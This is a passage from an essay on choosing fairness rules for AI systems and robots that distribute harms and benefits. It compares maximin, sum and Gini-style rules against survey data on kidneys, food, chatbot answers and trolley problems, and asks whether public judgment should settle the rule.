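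Maximin is a special case. The designer finds the highest level that everyone can be guaranteed, makes it everyone's floor, and then maximizes the total. This avoids the waste that plain maximin allows, since a plan that harmed someone for no benefit would have a lower total. But it works badly with bystander E, whose level is 0 under every plan. The floor is then 0, which every plan meets, so the sum selects Plan 1, while leximin would still select Plan 3.

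### Kidneys, food, chatbot answers and trolley problems

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four sets of human choices. In the first, people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity chose between recipients. In the third, 2,387 people compared answers from language models. The fourth came from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

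In the table, accuracy is how often the fitted preferences predicted a person's other choices. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side, so 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%. The last column is the total welfare lost, compared with the sum rule, if a randomly chosen person decides each case.

| Choices about | Accuracy | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
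| Kidneys | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The random judge resembles current practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard training on pooled human feedback has the same effect, on average, as answering each question the way a randomly sampled rater would, if the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. This training therefore does not maximize the sum, even though it pools everyone's answers.

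For language-model answers, the sum rule, pooled feedback and the random judge each left some people worse off than a coin flip would have. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. The reported runs use fixed floors rather than the maximin floor, so they don't show how much average welfare would be lost by giving the worst-off full priority.

A few people accounted for most of the loss from the floor, which pulled the model toward their very different preferences. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off, because the model could move back toward the sum rule's result. Protecting the worst-off therefore helps people with unusual preferences and leaves almost everyone else worse off. This conflict was less of a problem for kidneys and food, where people mostly agreed on which features counted in an option's favor and disagreed about how much.

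In the kidney data, "worst-off" describes a respondent whose opinion the model overrides, not a patient who goes without a kidney. A floor could therefore protect a respondent who wants to penalize obese patients without protecting the patients. A considerate penalty would have to apply the floors to the people who bear the losses. The language-model data come closer to this because the raters resemble the users who will read the answers.

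The welfare figures are also hard to compare between people. The method infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so someone who answers erratically seems to have little at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a floor that doesn't depend on anyone's units, which limits each person's loss to 5% of the most they could gain. A few people again accounted for almost all the loss.

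The trolley data are poor evidence about how to distribute harm. Respondents chose which group would die, so they couldn't spread a smaller harm over more people. The characters included doctors, criminals and homeless people, so the answers partly show whom respondents favor, and a rule that satisfies anonymity must ignore such preferences. The fitted preferences are also unreliable. Their average log loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 they would have scored by assigning a 50% chance to every option.

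### Which rule fits best

No pure rule matches these choices. People added 68 seconds of pain to protect one person, which the sum can't explain, and most people took 23 meals from a single child, which minimax loss can't explain. When Zoh and colleagues tested both rules directly, a mixture of the two predicted choices much better than either alone.

Their mixture is close to a generalized Gini rule. Applied to levels, it gives the worst-off person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.05. A floor combined with the sum may fit as well, but none of these experiments on losses compared the two.

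In the experiments on meals and pain, all the recipients started in the same position, so the person who lost most also ended up lowest. The results therefore can't show whether people care about how much someone loses or how badly off they end up, a distinction that matters for bystanders. The next table shows the two fitted models applied to the four plans, with a point treated as a meal and the 10-second allowance left out.

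| Model fitted to | Choice if applied to losses | Choice if applied to levels |
|---|---|---|
| Lost meals | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |
| Seconds of pain | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |

Both models choose Plan 2 when applied to losses, although that plan takes half of what D had and fails the combined Pareto and Pigou–Dalton test against Plan 4. When applied to levels, they choose different plans. A designer who wants to know what people think about D would have to run an experiment in which the recipients start out unequal.

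The evidence on gains and losses is also incomplete. Students who divided money in Tokyo and participants who divided pain in South Korea both favored the worst-off more often than not, but the amounts and trade-offs differed too much to show whether this preference is stronger for gains or for losses. Hsu and colleagues ran trials in which children gained meals, but reported only those with losses. *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice* (Schokkaert and Overlaet, 1989) suggests, based on a survey, that sharing a surplus and sharing a cost need different treatment. The results on AI assistants that hand out benefits may therefore not apply to robots that cause harm.

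### Should public judgment settle the rule?

One argument for following public judgment is that a designer who picks maximin or the sum decides whose interests give way, and Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers should not impose their own moral beliefs on people who hold different ones. Another is that moral judgments, according to Yaari and Bar-Hillel, test a theory of justice much as observations test other theories, so a sharp conflict with considered judgments counts against a rule.

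A popular rule can still be unjust. No plan is better than Plan 1 for A, B and D, so if the four bystanders voted, C would bear the whole loss. Asking people to choose before they know their position helps here, and the choices that favored the worst-off were also more stable. But whoever runs the procedure still decides which principles to offer and how to word them, and the study with neutral labels suggests that wording can matter. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their results can inform the moral question but can't settle it.

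People's judgments can also be prejudiced. *Racial Ingroup Bias and Efficiency Consideration Influence Distributive Decisions* finds that favoritism toward one's own racial group affects how people divide resources. A designer can reduce this bias by hiding recipients' identities or by accepting only rules that satisfy anonymity. Both remedies rely on a moral principle that the designer holds regardless of what respondents say.

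It is also unclear whose judgment should count. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* describes how children from three cultures divided the proceeds of joint work. Those from a modern Western society shared them in proportion to what each child had contributed, while those from an African pastoralist society ignored contributions. The designer of a robot for a shared kitchen can ask the people who use the kitchen, but for a robot sold worldwide there is no obvious group to ask. Even the same person may answer differently when asked again, as respondents to the kidney survey did for 6.9% of repeated questions.

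These objections count against copying survey results into a penalty, but they don't justify ignoring the public. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expect theory and judgment to correct each other, and accept that a good enough theory may eventually override some judgments. A designer can do the same by first excluding rules that fail anonymity or the Pareto principle, then asking bystanders about what those tests don't settle, such as where to set a floor or how many small losses outweigh a large one. Their answers would rule out Plan 2 only if the designer told them that D started with less.
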